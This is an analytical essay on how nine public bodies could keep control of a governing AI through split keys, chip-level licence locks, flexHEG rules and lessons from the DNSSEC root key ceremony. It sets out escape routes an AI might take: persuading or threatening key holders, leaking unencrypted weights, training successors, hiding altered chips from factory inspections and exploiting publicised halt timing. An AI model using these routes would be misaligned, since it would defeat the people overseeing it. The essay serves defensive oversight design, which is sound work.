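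If the nine bodies did encrypt everything under a shared key, each answer would stay unreadable until six of them helped to decrypt it. The server could keep calculating without their permission, but its answers would have no effect outside. The bodies would also have to act on every answer, and an AI that makes thousands of decisions a day would leave them no time to read each one. They would probably automate decryption, which would weaken their control just as automatic licence renewals would.

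### The proposals by Trask and on LessWrong

In 2017, Andrew Trask suggested using encryption to contain an AI. His tutorial *Building Safe A.I.* shows how to train a small neural network on unencrypted data while its weights stay encrypted. Thieves couldn't use the network, and nobody could understand its predictions without the key. Trask argued that this would give people power over a superintelligence, because the outside world would look encrypted to it as well. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that a superintelligence could probably persuade its keepers to let it out, and that nobody would be able to reason about what such a system wanted.

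Trask's scheme has a single key. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a later LessWrong post, proposes splitting the key among n custodians. Developers would train and run an AGI under homomorphic encryption, and m of the custodians would have to cooperate before anyone could send it a readable question or get a readable answer. The custodians would never see the whole key, because they would combine their shares inside a program scrambled by indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works but still lets it run. They would monitor the AGI's inputs and outputs, and if they saw signs of bad behaviour, they would destroy enough shares that fewer than m remained, leaving the AGI unable to understand or influence the world.

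The proposer listed many of the weaknesses: the enormous amount of computation, the bottleneck of passing every question through a quorum, the difficulty of recognising bad behaviour, and the chance that the AI would break the encryption. Commenters focused on the custodians, who must read the decrypted output to notice that something is wrong and are therefore exposed to whatever the AI writes. One commenter added that real custodians were likely to be careless. The commenter's reason was that people had said not to worry about language models because they weren't agents, then promptly connected them to tools that let them act.

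Another commenter thought that a physical switch for the server room, with a key for each of N people, would do nearly the same job, and that "the shutdown switch was never the weak part". An AI could exploit a flaw in the hardware, persuade someone to leak it to people who wouldn't encrypt it, threaten m of the key holders, or be so helpful that people let it run the world.

The proposer conceded that people are the weakest link and claimed only a marginal improvement over a physical switch. The main advantage was protection against theft, since encrypted weights are useless without the key, while anyone who steals the hardware behind an ordinary switch has a working AI. Custodians could also stay anonymous, which would make them harder to threaten. Developers could still have a physical switch as well.

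The reply about theft is good, and it holds for any design that never exposes the weights. The reply about anonymity doesn't carry over to a governing AI, because people need to know which courts and parliaments have the keys to hold them accountable. The objection about helpfulness is much more serious here, because an AI that already governs is past that stage.

### Dissolution by destroying shares

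A blocking set of n−k+1 holders can make the encrypted weights permanently unreadable by destroying their key shares. That takes five holders under a 5-of-9 rule and four under a 6-of-9 rule. This doesn't depend on a machine carrying out a shutdown order, and nobody can reverse the decision later by forging or stealing a signature.

The threshold k determines both how many bodies are needed to unlock the AI and how many are needed to destroy it. If the founders want at least seven of the nine bodies to agree before anyone can destroy the AI, k has to be 3, which lets any three bodies unlock it. Shares lost by accident also count towards destruction.

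How quickly destroying shares stops the AI depends on where the weights are. If several servers compute jointly on weights split between them, the AI stops as soon as too few servers are left. If the shares simply add up to the weights, as in Comet's example, losing one server is enough to stop it. But a protected machine that has already decrypted the weights will keep running until somebody switches it off.

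Speed also matters because a partial destruction of shares can be reversed. If four holders destroy their shares under a 5-of-9 rule and a fifth hesitates, the remaining five can still recover the key, and they could issue new shares to friendlier bodies before the fifth decides. Holders who intend to dissolve the AI should probably agree in private and act at the same time.

Holders can't prove that they haven't kept copies of their shares. With nine holders and a threshold of five, if five claim to have destroyed their shares and one is lying, that holder and the other four still have enough shares to use the key. Six holders would have to claim destruction to allow for one liar, and seven to allow for two. If all nine claim it, the key remains usable only if at least five lied.

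Destroying a key, even honestly, works only if there is no backup. The encrypted backups that Petrie recommends for licence keys would make it possible to recover a destroyed key. Backups might also exist by accident. If a court's IT department copies every disk each night, the court could destroy its share and still have it on the previous night's tape. Shares would be safer in devices that can't export them, but if a device broke, its share would be lost.

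An AI could also run without the key holders if a readable copy of its weights existed. Developers normally train a model without encryption and save many versions, so readable copies exist before the weights are encrypted. Any machine that has since decrypted the weights might have leaked them, perhaps to the AI itself. Training under encryption from the start, as Trask and the LessWrong proposer suggest, would avoid this, but training takes vastly more computation than producing answers, and producing answers under encryption is already too slow.

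Finally, there must be no successor system. Engineers who still have the data and the training method could build a similar model, and a company could train one on the governing AI's published decisions. The AI might also have trained a replacement to run the power stations. That system would have its own weights, so it would keep running after the nine bodies had destroyed every share.

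## What hardware must exist for a valid order to take effect?

Nobody can yet run a large model at a useful speed while its weights stay encrypted, so halting a governing AI depends on the hardware that runs it. Some device there must check the signatures on a stop order and interrupt something the AI needs, even when the AI, the data centre's owner or a government tries to make the device ignore the order.

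The simplest such device is a circuit breaker. Engineers could fit one to the power supply of each data centre, store the nine bodies' public keys in it and have it cut the power when it receives six valid signatures. This needs no new chips, and Petrie calls direct physical control of data centres the most straightforward way to govern AI. But a breaker only cuts power to the building it is fitted to, so anyone who moves the chips elsewhere or runs a cable around the breaker can restart the AI.

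No hardware lock can prevent a wrongful halt by someone who controls the building. If one country hosts all the data centres, it can cut the power on its own, even if the founding agreement requires six signatures. Spreading the data centres among several countries makes it harder for any one of them to halt the AI, provided the AI can keep running on the sites that remain.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

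Petrie would put the check inside the chip, in thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block does a simple job that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or steering data left or right according to the first bit of its address. It works only while it has an allowance:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and it refuses to work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, which the chip's owner passes to whoever authorises use.
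3. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry, then adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops.

The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, at two licences per block per day, would use about 36 trillion licences in five years. The chance that a new nonce would then match any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

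Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of these circuits would need 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

Petrie wants to reverse the usual situation in computer security, where a defender has to stop every attack but an attacker needs to succeed only once. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the working circuits beside them, then do the same on the next chip. Different blocks could also use different cryptography, so that one mathematical breakthrough wouldn't unlock them all.

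Some blocks could work without cryptography. In one version, a block and its authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence reveals 50 that the block selects at random. After a hundred licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. That would take around 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one per second. Key holders could split the bits with Shamir's scheme and recover only the 50 they were about to reveal.

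Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret project that has about a billion dollars and wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more. Defending against a state that openly tries to unlock chips in its possession is a more ambitious goal, since the state may have helped to manufacture them or know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography. Defending against a governing AI with help from a state is also this harder problem. Petrie does not specify how the people with the authorisation keys decide when to use them.

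### Twenty billion licences a day

If a million chips each have 10,000 blocks that need two licences a day, the authorisers must issue 20 billion licences a day. Nine public bodies can't review these one by one. They could let a computer sign automatically, but whoever controlled that computer would then control the AI.

It would be better for the bodies to sign once for a whole list of nonces. A hash tree combines the nonces' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains. The quorum signs that hash, and each block gets the signature and the roughly 34 intermediate hashes it needs to check that its nonce is on a list of ten billion. The blocks would need some extra circuitry, but parliaments and courts could go back to making one decision per licence period.

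Petrie's blocks check ECDSA signatures, a common type whose signing formula includes division by a secret number. Holders therefore can't simply add up partial signatures as they do in FROST. Threshold versions of ECDSA exist but are more complicated, so Schnorr signatures might be a better choice for a chip designed for a quorum.

The public key is part of the circuit, so it is as hard for the key holders to replace as for an attacker. If someone steals the matching private key, every chip with that public key stays exposed until it is scrapped.

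If the allowance starts at zero when a chip powers on, a thief who unplugs a chip to steal it gets one that won't run. But a power cut also halts the AI until a quorum's licences reach the chips, and if the AI schedules power stations, people would have to restart the grid without it. The chips need no connection between renewals. Chandra and colleagues require this of their own licensing system, in which nothing the AI does from moment to moment may depend on reaching the authorities.

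### A processor that enforces rules

Petrie's security blocks control only whether a chip may run. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would also let a quorum decide what the chip may compute. Dalrymple, then at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had the original idea. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed a version in which k of n authorised parties sign each change to the rules. A three-part study followed in April 2025.

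*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with two main components. A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can inspect and block what goes in and out. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips. If sensors detect a break-in, the enclosure erases the secret keys and can destroy the AI chip, for example by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. This mechanism is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

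A guarantee processor could count the computation used to train a model and stop at a limit. It could also encrypt a model's weights so that only approved devices can read them. Petrie's other design has no such protection against copying.

No chip can enforce a rule that depends on why someone runs a computation. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the example of a model that looks for weaknesses in a computer system. The same calculation helps an owner who wants to fix the system and a criminal who wants to break in. A guarantee processor also couldn't distinguish a fair regulation from an abusive one, so the nine bodies would have to judge that themselves.

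In the February talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) said that owners should be sure the device won't leak or alter their data, whatever updates it receives. Governments should also be sure they can prevent forbidden computations, even if the owner has secret help from a foreign state. Every restriction should follow a published policy, with no hidden way to shut down a particular owner.

Dalrymple wants policies to be updatable about every ten minutes, so that people could respond to an AI catastrophe as it happens. The updates could arrive by one-way broadcast, which would let chips in an isolated data centre receive new rules without sending anything out. Petrie's security blocks need two-way contact because each licence is a response to a nonce, and each chip sends out about 10 kilobytes per renewal.

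A ten-minute update helps only if people can agree on it that quickly and the device can't ignore it. If the rules also expired every ten minutes, a governing AI that blocked the broadcast would soon halt itself. But the key holders would have to renew the rules 52,560 times a year, so they would certainly automate the renewals. The 2025 overview suggests a slower schedule, such as a compulsory update every three months, with the option to shorten the interval.

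### Who can change the rules?

Control of a flexHEG chip depends on who can approve its updates. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a short program that accepts an update once k of the authorised signers have signed its hash. An update can also change the list of signers or the number required, which Dalrymple calls "a quorum to change the quorum".

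This solves the problem of a public key that nobody can replace, but it can turn a brief theft of keys into permanent control. Under a 6-of-9 rule, someone who controlled six keys for an hour could sign an update that replaced all nine. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for some updates than for others. A founding agreement could require eight of nine signatures to change the signers, and perhaps a month's delay before the change took effect, so that the rightful holders could cancel it.

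For agreements between states, Aarne and Petrie start from a simple arrangement in which a small group of major states or blocs, called approvers, must all sign any new set of rules. Each set expires after a fixed time, such as three months, unless a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extends it.

Requiring everyone's consent makes it hard for some states to use the rules against others. It also lets the approver most tolerant of risk decide how much risk everyone takes, and each extra approver slows the response to new dangers. Smaller states could share one approver's seat, which would give them a reason to join.

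The alternative is to require only k of n votes. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to resist this unless they have enough votes to block a proposal, since the others could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip one state relied on. They say blocking takes n−k votes, but it takes n−k+1, because withholding only n−k leaves the k votes needed to pass the proposal.

Expiry dates force owners to install new rules instead of keeping old ones they prefer. But they also mean that an approver could cause every chip to lock down by refusing to sign new rules. A state that had secretly unlocked its own chips would have a strong reason to refuse. Letting some approvers extend the old rules removes this threat, but those approvers could publicly agree to a strict update and secretly extend the old rules for their own data centres.

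Aarne and Petrie offer several partial remedies. An extension could require more approvers, though this makes it easier to hold the system hostage. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two could threaten the third. Chips could also report which version they are running, but an owner might claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Finally, each approver's signing key could be kept in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions.

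If nine bodies used the basic arrangement to oversee a governing AI, all nine would have to sign a new rule banning the AI. Any five could keep the old rules in force by extending them. Five could also halt the AI by refusing to extend the rules, but this might take three months and would also stop every other chip under the same rules. Protecting states from new restrictions is sensible in a treaty between rivals. In an emergency, however, stopping the AI should be easier than keeping it running, so the bodies would need a separate stop order with a lower threshold.

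Aarne and Petrie consider it reasonable to give every approver a veto over the continued operation of chips used in AI research, since the results could affect everyone. Chips that run essential services could have looser rules, so that one refusal wouldn't shut down power stations. A governing AI would fall under the looser rules, even though it might be the system people most needed to stop.

### Rules that nobody can take away

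A fallback ruleset is a minimum set of permissions that a chip returns to when its current rules expire. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. The fallback might allow any computation on a small group of chips, which would protect ordinary users from censorship and make an expired ruleset less disastrous. States might also accept majority voting more readily if losing a vote still left them with these permissions. The fallback would be hard to build into early versions, and if it had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the users' cooperation.

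A fallback that safely limits research might leave a governing AI running. Training a large model takes a huge number of chips working together, but running one takes far fewer, possibly few enough to count as a small group. Aarne and Petrie also mention permanently allowing approved workloads, such as running models that have passed safety checks. If the governing AI were on that list, the nine bodies could never use these chips to dissolve it. Any fallback for its hardware should therefore prevent the AI itself from running, and perhaps allow only a simple backup program.

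A ratchet allows rules to change in only one direction. Aarne and Petrie describe one in which rules can only become more permissive. Designers could achieve this by making updates voluntary, because owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. This protects owners from future abuse, and it might suit a world that had banned most large computations after a serious accident and wanted to relax the ban gradually. But nobody could tighten the rules after discovering a new danger, or force owners to install a security fix.

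Dalrymple wants updates to be able to rule out certain future policies irreversibly. For a governing AI, the more useful restriction of this kind would protect the power to stop it. Aarne and Petrie warn that vague promises, such as never disadvantaging a particular state, are very hard to turn into code. A rule such as "a stop order never needs more than six signatures" is much easier to check. It would have to be in a part of the device that no update could alter, so people could not raise the limit if they later decided that six was too few.

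### How well has protected hardware held up?

All these rules assume that the hardware resists tampering. The closest existing technology is the trusted execution environment, a protected machine to which a quorum could release the key to an AI's weights.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne noted that Nvidia didn't claim its version would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Researchers had also found serious flaws in such systems that an attacker could exploit without touching the machine. Physical enclosures had a better record. Four devices, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines, held the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard, and nobody had publicly broken them, although an older IBM device had been broken. Petrie and Aarne still thought states could probably defeat the best enclosures available. These enclosures also don't have to shed the 1,200 watts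 of heat that a single large AI chip can produce.

Later that year, researchers published three physical attacks on trusted execution environments. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, defeated protections on Intel and AMD servers with equipment that cost about $50. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted the key that an Intel server uses to prove it is genuine, for under $1,000. TEE.fail, from an overlapping team, then did the same to newer Intel and AMD systems for under $1,000, and showed that the stolen keys could undermine Nvidia's protected mode for AI chips. Intel and AMD regard physical attacks of this kind as outside what these features are designed to prevent.

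These results are a problem for splitting the key to an AI's weights. With a signing key stolen from a protected computer, an attacker can make an ordinary computer look protected. Six honest bodies could then check its report, find nothing wrong and send it their shares of the weights key. The attacker needs physical access to a protected machine, which the government or company hosting a data centre has. An AI would need human helpers or robots to get that access.

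The attacks don't directly apply to Petrie's security blocks, which contain a public key and no secret worth stealing. But the blocks are untested, because nobody has made a chip that contains them.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware for treaties only has to show inspectors that someone has broken it, as the seals and cameras at nuclear sites do, and doesn't have to be impossible to break. That standard is reasonable when cheating takes thousands of chips and months of work. It is less reassuring for a governing AI because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, extracting a powerful model may take only one compromised device. Copies of the model could be running elsewhere by the time an inspector found the broken seal.

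### What exists now

Ansari rates 20 kinds of hardware control by how close they are to use. Cloud companies already have billing records and power readings that could reveal large AI projects. Chips that measure and limit their own use still need research, and Ansari cites an earlier review that found no working prototypes. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work was under way on a flexHEG demonstration that would use off-the-shelf parts and cost less than $5,000 a unit, but the demonstration wasn't meant to be fully secure.

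Ansari also compares the main designs. Petrie's has thousands of independent locks but leaves each one exposed on the surface of the chip. A flexHEG has a single processor to protect, which is easier to enclose but gives an attacker only one target. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. The cheapest option would adapt the performance counters already on Nvidia's H100, but these are easy to reach through software because they were built for debugging. Ansari suggests using the counters first, where owners cooperate, and enclosed processors later, for rivals who don't trust each other.

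US lawmakers have concentrated on smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require exported AI chips to verify their location. The bill as introduced didn't require an off-switch, and location verification doesn't stop a chip from running.

Nvidia publicly opposed building kill switches into chips in August 2025, days after Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw outside the owner's control that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US promoted in the 1990s and abandoned after researchers found weaknesses. Reber considers software for wiping a lost phone different because the owner chooses to use it.

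Part of this argument is about secret access, which flexHEG's published design and one-way updates are meant to prevent. Requiring a quorum also makes a stolen key less dangerous. The point about permanence is harder to answer, particularly for Petrie's built-in public keys, and Petrie accepts that a faulty block could stop a chip that is entitled to run. When the owner might be a government protecting its AI from the other key holders, removing the owner's control is the purpose of the hardware.

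*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) argues that shutting down a whole chip is too drastic for many threats and disrupts other work on the same system. It proposes hardware that can slow AI down by degrees and operates at a level the model can't reach. The nine bodies might agree to slow a governing AI sooner than to stop it.

### Waiting for the old chips to die

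As in Buterin's plan, these locks would take years to have an effect, even with the manufacturers' full support. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add them to all the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for the most advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers had begun in October 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely enough.

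Retrofitting could be faster. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising part to replace is the network card that connects AI chips to the rest of the data centre, because much of the data already passes through it. They propose a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million. A modified network card would be easier to remove than a circuit inside the chip, so it would need a good enclosure.

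Old chips will still exist after they stop being useful for advanced research. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a significant fraction of the world's computing power will remain outside any hardware controls for a long transition. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these chips, with inspections to check that nobody is collecting them into large clusters. They expect good coverage, since a few large companies own most of the chips, but admit that it would be difficult to prove that no government had a secret data centre. They would probably exempt gaming chips, which are too scattered to be worth controlling.

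This approach is designed to govern the most advanced AI, whose developers need enormous numbers of the newest chips. To survive a shutdown, a governing AI would need only enough old chips to run one copy of itself. Until the old chips wear out, the nine bodies must be able to switch off the locked hardware and must also keep the weights from leaving it.

### When the AI oversees the factory

Aarne and Petrie want strict supervision of the factories that make guarantee processors. Manufacturing machines could require an international representative's approval before producing any other design. Representatives of rival blocs would watch the production lines, and an independent body would test the finished chips. Inspectors would also examine about one device in a thousand in detail, including by imaging its internal circuits.

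If inspectors check a random 1 in 1,000 devices and 1,000 devices have been compromised, the chance that they pick at least one compromised device is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If only 100 have been compromised, the chance is about 10%, and 100 chips are probably enough to run a copy of a large model. Random sampling is therefore much better at catching someone cheating on a large training project than at catching an AI hiding on a small number of chips.

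Inspectors are less likely to catch altered chips if the AI helps to run the factory. A governing AI with authority over industry might schedule the production lines, design the next chip or operate the software that compares images of the chips with the approved design. It could steer altered chips away from the inspectors or report that they matched. Building two guarantee processors in rival countries and requiring their outputs to agree would protect against either country cheating, but not against an AI that worked for both.

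Inspectors could take some of these tasks back. They could number the finished chips, publish the list and use the next random value from drand to choose which ones to examine, so that neither the factory nor the AI could influence the sample. People could then compare the images on computers that the AI had never managed. This would be slow, and modern chips have so many parts that people would still need software they trusted.

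A governing AI might also order chips without locks. Aarne and Petrie note that any state able to make its own chips could gradually leave an agreement this way, though the other parties would have time to react. They would have less time if the AI also compiled the production statistics. The founding agreement should therefore keep chip design, manufacture and inspection outside the AI's authority, and the locks should be in place before the AI takes office.

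## What does the DNSSEC root key ceremony show?

The locks proposed for AI chips are untested, but since 2010 small groups of key holders have controlled the hardware that signs for the root of the internet's naming system. That system, the DNS, turns a name such as example.org into the numeric address of a computer. Anyone who can forge its answers can send a bank's customers to a fake site. DNSSEC extends the DNS with digital signatures that let a resolver (a server that looks up names for users) detect a forgery. The signatures form a chain, in which the root's signature confirms .org's key and .org's signature confirms example.org's. The root key signing key is at the top of the chain, and Arends (2026), in *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, calls it "the single trust anchor" of the system. Every resolver that checks signatures stores the public half of this key. A thief with the private half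 could forge a chain for any name, and if the root's signatures expired, lookups would fail on all those resolvers.

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, manages the root key through an affiliate that performs the functions of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). A company called Verisign uses a separate key every day to sign the root's list of top-level domains. The root key signs only the short set of keys that resolvers need to check Verisign's signatures. Nobody may help to control both the root key and Verisign's key.

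### From the safe to the signature

IANA normally uses the key at four ceremonies a year, which it divides between two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) documents the one in El Segundo on 12 August, which had a slot from 1 p.m. to 5 p.m. and the following day in reserve. The rules are in IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025). They require at least seven people in four roles, and a ceremony goes roughly like this:

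1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together.
2. Two safe controllers open the safes, which contain the signing devices and a set of safe deposit boxes.
3. At least three crypto officers, who are independent of ICANN and Verisign, unlock their boxes with metal keys. Each takes out a smart card in a numbered, tamper-evident bag.
4. Staff start a signing computer that has no network connection. They set its clock by hand.
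5. They bring in Verisign's request on removable media, after comparing its hash with Verisign by phone or another separate channel.
6. The officers insert their cards, one at a time, into a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and signs with it without releasing it. The HSM then signs the request.
7. They switch the HSM off, and the administrator copies the logs for the auditors.

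Every card also has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). The PIN therefore adds no real secrecy, and security depends on who has the cards and who is in the room.

Anyone can watch the ceremonies live, and a few observers can attend in person (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 59*, 2025). After the August 2026 ceremony, IANA published the original script and a copy with handwritten-style annotations, footage from three audit cameras, the logs, and the signing computer's operating system with its hash. It also published a certificate showing that two old HSMs had been destroyed. Staff in Culpeper filmed the maintenance of both safes as separate ceremonies that April (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 61*, 2026).

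One ceremony covers a whole quarter. The HSM signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day slot, and every signature lasts 21 days so that it overlaps with the next. This works much like a running licence, because resolvers that check signatures would stop working if the officers stopped meeting. But if the officers had refused to sign in August 2026, the signatures from the previous ceremony would have lasted until about 10 October, more than eight weeks later.

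### Three of seven and five of seven

Two different quorums protect the root key:

| | Using the key | Recovering it from backup |
|---|---|---|
| Holders | Crypto officers | Recovery key share holders |
| Number required | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Number who can block | 5 | 3 |
| What a holder keeps | A metal key to a deposit box at the site | A share in a tamper-evident bag, in a place the holder controls |
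| What the quorum does | Activates the HSM | Rebuilds a key that decrypts the backups |

IANA describes only the 5-of-7 arrangement as threshold secret sharing, the kind of splitting that Shamir invented. Its shares rebuild a storage key that encrypts the backup copies of the root key, so five holders who secretly pooled their shares would still need to get a copy out of IANA's safes. On the newer HSMs, the equivalent of the storage key is called a domain key, and crypto officers may also take part in rebuilding it.

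IANA says it splits the data needed to activate the HSM across the officers' cards. The device may use similar mathematics to do this, but the cards divide access to the HSM.

The lower threshold suits a quarterly task. If each holder had an independent 10% chance of being absent, a 3-of-7 quorum would fail 0.02% of the time and a 5-of-7 quorum 2.6% of the time. Recovery is much rarer, and restoring the key to a new device is a good opportunity to steal it, so requiring more people makes sense.

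IANA claims that the chance of finding enough colluders is below one in a million, assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest. At that rate, the chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about 0.4%, so most of the claimed protection must come from the four people who open the doors and safes. The calculation treats these four as independent, but they appear to work for the operator, and an order from management could sway them all at once. Assuming independence is as optimistic here as it was for the nine bodies.

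### A whole key inside one device

The HSM contains the complete private key and signs with it. The officers' cards only switch the device on, so the ceremony uses a quorum to control access rather than a threshold signature. An attacker who defeated a single HSM would have the whole key.

A FROST signer helps sign one particular message, whereas a crypto officer unlocks an HSM that then signs what the computer sends it. The ceremony relies on the script, the hash comparison and the witnesses to ensure that the computer sends the right request. IANA requires a quorum of officers to stay in the room while the HSM is active, but distracted officers could fail to notice that it is signing the wrong thing.

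With this arrangement, the officers don't have to maintain cryptographic equipment, and resolvers only need to check an ordinary signature. The arrangement works because everyone accepts that one organisation will own the machine. Nine public bodies that distrust one another would first have to agree on whose building to put the machine in, and a threshold signature would let them avoid that argument.

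### Noisy signals, a stuck safe and obsolete hardware

The first serious delay was caused by confusing reports from resolvers, not by the key holders. ICANN planned to replace the original 2010 root key in October 2017, so resolvers all over the world had to learn the new public key first. According to Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, a recently developed feature let some resolvers report which keys they trusted. Some listed keys that had never been used for the root, and others listed the new key one moment and only the old one the next. ICANN postponed the change for a year and used the time to contact operators and software developers who had neglected to add the new key.

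ICANN went ahead with the change on 11 October 2018. Four days later, its *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption and no sign that a significant number of users had lasting problems. The harm did not come close to the threshold at which ICANN had agreed to consider going back to the old key.

In February 2020, staff in El Segundo could not open one of the safes and had to postpone a ceremony for several days. Having all seven officers present, honest and with working keys would not have helped. A threshold protects against losing individual holders, but when the HSMs and cards are all in the same room, one faulty lock can prevent every holder from acting.

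The pandemic arrived a few weeks later, and on 7 April 2020 IANA changed its policy so that a ceremony could produce signatures further ahead than usual. Normally, no signature may expire more than 180 days in the future. Under the exception, the operator keeps the extra signatures secret and releases them as they come within that limit, provided that executives at both the operator and Verisign approve. Ceremony attendance also became remote and didn't return to normal until 2022.

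Signing in advance and letting officers take part remotely kept the DNS running but weakened the quorum. If the holders authorise a year of signatures, for example, they can't change their minds in month three, because the operator already has the signatures. An officer watching on a screen can't put a card into a machine, so somebody on site has to do it. This was a sensible compromise for the DNS. The overseers of a governing AI would face the same problem if they stockpiled spare licences, and an emergency would tempt them to do so.

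The next problem was obsolete hardware. IANA generated a new root key on 27 April 2023 but abandoned it before using it, because the manufacturer's support for its HSMs was ending and the key would have outlasted them. The manufacturer's notice appears to date from early March, several weeks before the ceremony. In a message reposted in *DNS security and key ceremonies*, Kim Davies, the head of IANA, wrote about buying spare units and reconditioning old ones with new batteries. IANA eventually moved to HSMs from another company, Thales, and generated the current key on 26 April 2024.

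That move also required a change to the rules. IANA had relied on devices rated level 4, the top rating under an older US government standard. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) explains that the practice statements now also allow level 3 under the newer standard, which gives the operators more vendors to choose from. If the nine bodies' founding agreement named one exact security rating for its hardware, they could find twenty years later that no device on sale had that rating.

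### The change of October 2026

The key generated in 2024 entered the root zone in January 2025. Resolvers with automatic updates trust a new key after they have seen it for 30 days with the old key's signature. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had adopted the 2024 key, according to ICANN's *Preparing for the Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026).

A different measurement was much less encouraging. APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, placed tests in online advertisements to find out which keys users' resolvers trusted. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) reports that in April, fewer than 20% of users behind resolvers that check signatures showed clear support for the new key. APNIC thought this improbable and blamed the test, which relies on an error message that tends to make software ask another resolver. Resolver counts are also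 a weak guide to how many users would be affected, because one resolver may serve a single laptop or millions of people. So a few months before the change, nobody could say with much confidence how many users it would cut off.

ICANN prepared for a failed change by having the HSM sign four versions of the next quarter's key sets at the August ceremony. One was for making the change, one was for staying in the current phase, and two were for backing out. If the change had gone badly, staff could have reversed it without calling the officers back.

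The root began using the new key on 11 October 2026. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, relays ICANN's 15 October announcement that the change was complete and had gone as planned. ICANN also said that it had received reports of some affected systems and was still assessing whether the change was the cause. The notice doesn't include the number of systems or users affected, so it is too early to call the disruption negligible.

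IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the root on 22 March, according to its *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Until the revocation, IANA can still reverse the change. The revocation won't reach every machine. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still trusted the original 2010 key in July 2026, more than seven years after its revocation. If some AI hardware likewise kept trusting revoked keys, a thief who had stolen those keys could still use them to command it.

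IANA now hopes to change the key about every three years and to publish each new key roughly two years before it is needed. The long standby period is also meant to provide a trusted replacement if something happens to the current key. Designers of AI hardware could copy this by building in a standby public key from the start, with its private shares held by different people.

### Borrowing the ceremony for an AI

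The nine bodies that oversee a governing AI could adopt many of these practices directly. A published script and outside witnesses would make it hard for anyone to slip a different order into a signing session. Using a computer with no network connection and a clock set by hand would deny the AI two easy ways to interfere. Once a year, IANA requires everyone who holds shares of the recovery key to prove that they still have them. Parliaments and courts should do the same, since they are at least as likely to lose a share over thirty years.

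IANA's plan for a lost key is also worth copying, because it leaves enough time to replace the key. Each ceremony takes place at least 33 days before the new signatures are needed. If staff find at the ceremony that the key is gone, they have 48 hours to produce a replacement and must then give resolver operators at least 30 days to install it, which leaves about a day to spare. IANA tests its recovery plans regularly, and if one site is lost, the other should be able to take over fully within a week.

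Keeping the root key at two distant sites protects it against fires and earthquakes, but both sites are in the United States, so one government could send police to each of them. The nine bodies would need sites in different countries, spread so that no one country could close enough of them to prevent a quorum.

The schedule is a bigger obstacle. IANA's policy is to be able to hold a ceremony with 30 days' notice, and a routine one takes an afternoon. That is fast enough for renewing licences, but an emergency stop order would need a separate, much faster procedure, with each holder able to sign from its own territory. The nine bodies could keep the full ceremony for creating keys, replacing holders and approving updates to the AI, and practise the emergency procedure several times a year.

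Publicity would also need some limits. Anyone, including an AI, can read a draft script before the ceremony and watch it live. Public drills are useful, but if a real attempt to halt a hostile system were broadcast live, the system would learn when the signatures were coming and who still had to sign. The bodies could record the session and publish everything once the halt had taken effect.

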